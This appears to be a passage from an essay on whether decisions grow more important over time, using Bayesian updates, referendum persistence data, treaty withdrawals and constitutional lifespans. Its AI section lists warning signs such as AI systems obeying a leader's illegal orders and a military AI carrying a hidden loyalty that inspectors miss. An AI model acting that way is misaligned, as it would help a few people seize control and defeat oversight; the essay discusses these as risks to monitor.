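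| Spread of power | People in each era still have large choices to make | Each person's share keeps shrinking | A small group takes control, or lasting protections prevent it | Concentrates and disperses repeatedly |

A decision that lasts may still be reversible. A law, for example, may last because nobody can repeal it or because nobody tries. For importance to keep rising, decisions must last when left alone but give way when people make a serious effort to change them. No decision would affect the distant future if every generation undid the last one's work, and later generations would have less to decide if one generation's work were impossible to undo.

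The peak-now column mostly describes a peak that ends in lock-in. If humanity reaches lasting safety instead, people may still be able to change almost everything. That outcome would show up as a large fall in the yearly risk of catastrophe.

### Observations that fit several views

Someone who thinks importance will keep rising and someone who thinks it peaks around now should both expect more powerful technology. If both give a 90% chance to a major advance in biotechnology within 30 years, that advance should not favor either view. It would count only against the views of people who had thought it less likely.

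Faster change has the same weakness, and so does a long rise in importance. In the earlier example of ten dangerous centuries, importance kept rising until the danger ended.

Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence of how high the risk is. Humanity has a 97% chance of getting through the next 30 years if the risk is 0.1% a year, and a 99.7% chance if it is 0.01%. Survival would therefore be only about 1.03 times as likely at the lower risk.

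### A worked update

Suppose someone gives even odds to "keeps rising" and "peaks around now" and considers no other view. They are watching for a particular event: within 30 years, a major country puts some of its founding rules beyond any legal amendment and has AI systems enforce them. They give this a 30% chance if importance peaks around now and a 10% chance if it keeps rising. These numbers are invented, but they make the event three times as likely on the peak-now view. If it happens, the probability of that view becomes

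(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 75%

If the event doesn't happen, the calculation uses 70% and 90%, and the probability of a peak falls to about 44%. Anyone who would count the event as evidence for a peak must also count its absence as weaker evidence against one.

The factor of three is a guess. Countries might entrench rules for reasons unrelated to how importance changes over time. To allow for this doubt, one can average the event's probability on each view and compare the averages.

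| Belief about the event | Chance if importance peaks around now | Chance if it keeps rising | Factor | Resulting probability of a peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The factor is certainly three | 30% | 10% | 3 | 75% |
| Even chance that the event is irrelevant and 10% likely on both views | 20% | 10% | 2 | 67% |
| Even chance that the event is irrelevant and 30% likely on both views | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 60% |
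| Even chance that the two probabilities are the wrong way round | 20% | 20% | 1 | 50% |

Averaging the factors themselves would be a mistake. In the last row, the factor is equally likely to be 3 or 1/3, so the event is no evidence at all, but the average factor of about 1.67 would give a probability of 62.5%.

How much an event raises the probability of one view depends on how likely the event is under all the others. Suppose each of the four views starts at 25%, and the event has a 30% chance under the peak-now view, 20% if there is no steady trend, and 10% under each of the other two, including the rising view. If the event happens, the probability of the peak-now view rises to 43%, which is three times that of the rising view but still below 50%.

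A second event with the same factor would raise the 75% to 90%, if the two were independent. But someone who began at 1% would reach only about 3% after the first event.

### Following decisions from the start

Researchers could avoid favouring decisions that happened to last by listing decisions as people make them and checking all of them after 20, 50 and 100 years.

The closest existing work uses American referendums. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *How long do policy changes matter?*, describes a study of more than 800 state policies put to a vote after 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Votes that close could easily have gone the other way, so the policies that narrowly failed show roughly what would have happened to those that narrowly passed if they had failed instead.

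A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The gap narrowed in the first few decades as many of the failed policies passed, and then it levelled off. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found a similar pattern of repeated attempts. Municipalities where a land-conservation vote narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums on average.

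Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a policy keeps it in force for at least 100 extra years on average, whereas charities that evaluate policy work typically assume about five. A reader objected that the charities use a short period partly because a policy's benefits can fade. Freitas-Groff agreed that 50 to 100 years might be a reasonable figure, since a law can remain in force after technology has made it pointless.

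The data best fit the explanation that people stop paying attention once a vote is over. Policies that affected more people or received more news coverage before the vote persisted less. This makes it risky to generalise from state referendums to the decisions that matter most for the long-run future, many of which attract constant attention.

Researchers could use the same method to test for a trend by comparing votes from different periods, each the same number of years after it was held. Suppose the gap between passed and failed policies after 20 years was 30 percentage points for votes held before 1930 and 50 points for votes held after 1980. That would be evidence that persistence had risen, at least for this kind of decision. The samples would need to be large. If 40% of one era's decisions and 50% of another's were still in force after 20 years, 200 decisions from each era would barely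 be enough to distinguish the difference from chance.

A random sample would also miss rare decisions that matter enormously. If one military decision in a million accounted for most of an era's importance, a sample of 1,000 would have only a 0.1% chance of including it. Researchers would do better to sample heavily from people in unusually powerful positions, such as heads of government and commanders of nuclear forces, although even that approach would probably have missed Arkhipov.

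### Recording judgements in advance

Another test is whether people can recognise important events when they happen. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that even a chronicler who knew everything that had happened so far could not do this reliably, because an event's significance depends on what happens afterwards.

In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) describe an ideal check, in which a team of trained experts would rate every event as it happened and another team would rate the same events by the same rules decades later. As a substitute, Risi and colleagues used almost two million cables that American diplomats sent between 1973 and 1979. They estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time from its labels, such as its secrecy level and whether the sender had marked it for senior officials. They then looked at which cables government historians later included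 in the official record of American foreign policy. The historians chose 1,723, fewer than one in 1,000.

The diplomats' labels contained some useful information. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events, such as the Iranian Revolution. But the highest-scoring cables were only about four percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring ones to enter the record. In a test on cables from 1979, a rule based on the labels picked 770, of which historians had chosen 17. A machine-learning model that also used the text picked 200, of which historians had chosen 27.

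People can recognise some enormous events, but they also raise many false alarms, so there is reason to be cautious about claims that a particular law or invention will prove decisive. This is weaker evidence about importance itself, because historians may choose a document for reasons largely unrelated to the long-run future.

Forecasters could also record what they expect particular policies to do. Before a close state referendum, each would estimate a measurable outcome, such as the child poverty rate in 25 years, both if the policy passes and if it fails. We can observe only one of those outcomes in each state, but across 100 close votes, results in the states where policies narrowly failed would show roughly what would have happened without them in the states where they passed. Tetlock's long-range forecasts included no such comparison.

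To find out whether foresight is improving, researchers would have to repeat the exercise with new forecasters and equally difficult questions. If the first round took place in 2027 and the second in 2037, they could not compare the two sets of 25-year forecasts until 2062. Better results in the second round would support the claim that knowledge is making people more influential, but would not show whether this will continue.

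### Counting reversals

Constitutions, treaties and technical standards offer quicker tests, because people have already made and reversed many of them. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that only half of national constitutions last more than 19 years. If they all faced the same steady risk, only about one in 38 would survive a century. The American pattern of early openness followed by centuries of rigidity is therefore unusual. Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), found that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions, and identified ambitious leaders as a principal threat.

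Treaties look much more durable. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt counted 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010 but only 572 cases in which a country left while others stayed, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications. Leaving hurts a country's relations with the other members, which ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. But governments may also stay in a treaty because it requires little of them or because they can ignore it.

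In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) found 387 withdrawals from formal intergovernmental organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. Good Authority's *Good to know* extends the data to 2026 and finds the same trend. Because the number of organisations has grown, the rate of withdrawal has fallen. In January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that only a handful of these are formal intergovernmental organisations.

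In about half of the withdrawals, the country later rejoined. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in the 1980s, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. In 2025 it announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026. A researcher would have counted the original decision to join as reversed in 2000 and 2020, but in force in 2010 and 2025. A good count would therefore follow each decision continuously instead of stopping at the first reversal.

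Technical standards should be easier to follow, because standards bodies usually record when one document replaces another. A researcher could take every internet standard from a given year and check how many are still in use 20 years later. But a new version that works with old equipment extends the original choice more than reverses it. Some standards also last without mattering much. Sweden has driven on the right since 1967, but its long-run future would probably have been much the same if it had kept driving on the left.

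Reversal rates alone aren't enough to determine whether importance is rising. If reversals become rare, decisions last longer, but later people may have lost the power to change them. Later people clearly have that power if reversals become common, but each decision then has a shorter effect. Researchers would need to record all serious attempts at reversal, including those that failed. If 500 old treaties remain in force and governments have tried to end only ten of them, the results of those ten attempts are better evidence about reversibility than the survival of the other 490.

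### Warning signs and reassuring signs from AI

If AI ends the trend by giving a few people lasting control, some of the steps should be visible. *New 80k problem profile*, a summary of the 80,000 Hours article on extreme power concentration, lists three: human labour loses value, small groups gain large AI workforces, and one developer may gain a huge lead. Forethought's summary of MacAskill's essay adds developments that could make the results permanent, such as AGI-enforced institutions, widespread space settlement and the first immortal beings.

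| What to watch | Warning sign | Reassuring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Control of force | A few people can direct police and soldiers through AI systems | Several independent officials must approve each use of force |
| Loyalty of AI systems | Systems obey a leader even when an order is illegal | Systems refuse illegal orders in tests by outsiders |
| Lead over rivals | One developer's unreleased systems move years ahead | Several developers in different countries stay close |
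| Ordinary people's bargaining power | Workers lose income and gain no other protection | People secure an income and political rights before automation |
| Limits on leaders | Leaders suspend safeguards and do not restore them | Courts enforce safeguards against a sitting leader |
| Permanence | AI enforces rules that nobody can amend | Major grants of power expire unless legislators renew them |

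The first five rows are about how concentrated power is, and the last is about whether that concentration could become permanent. A government might show all five warning signs and still fall within a decade.

Safeguards on paper are weak evidence because, as 80,000 Hours points out, power-seeking people in authority might remove them when they become inconvenient. It would be much more reassuring if a leader tried to remove a safeguard and failed, or lost an election and gave up control of the government's AI systems.

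Some warning signs would also be hard to see. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a military AI system has a hidden loyalty, and inspectors would find it 20% of the time if it existed. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 8%. If they would find it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. A clean inspection is reassuring only if people know how good the inspectors are, which they could test by planting hidden loyalties in other systems.

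### Limits on what anyone can observe

Only civilisations that survive can look back on their history. If 1,000 civilisations each faced a 10% risk of extinction per century, about 349 would survive ten centuries, compared with 990 if the risk were 0.1%. Historians in every surviving civilisation would find ten centuries without an extinction, however dangerous those centuries were. An outside observer could count the survivors, but each historian would know only that their own civilisation was one of them. Philosophers disagree about how much someone can infer from their own existence.

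Survivorship bias can make past decisions look less important than they were. If MacAskill's hunter-gatherer band had escaped extinction by entering the right valley, its descendants might find no trace of the danger. People can see present dangers before they know how they will end. Decisions could therefore seem to be growing more important over time even if they were not.

Some evidence of risk would exist whether or not anyone on Earth had survived. Craters on the Moon, for example, show how often asteroids strike. Smaller disasters and near misses can also help researchers estimate the risk of larger ones. But technologies that nobody has built yet have no comparable record.

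The other limit is time, because people must decide what to do before they can observe the distant future. Suppose a donor can do 10 units of good by acting now if importance peaks around now, but only 2 if it keeps rising. Waiting does 1 unit of good in the first case and 6 in the second. At even odds, the expected value is 6 units for acting now and 3.5 for waiting. The donor should wait only if the probability of a peak is below about 31%. To get there from even odds, the donor would need evidence at least 2.25 times as likely on the rising view as on the peak-now view, and would need it before the decision has to be made.

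Early results can sometimes predict later ones. In Freitas-Groff's data, most of the change came in the first few decades, so a policy's effect after 30 years was a fairly good guide to its effect after 100. There is no similar data showing how well a decision's effects over the first 100 years predict its effects over the next million years.
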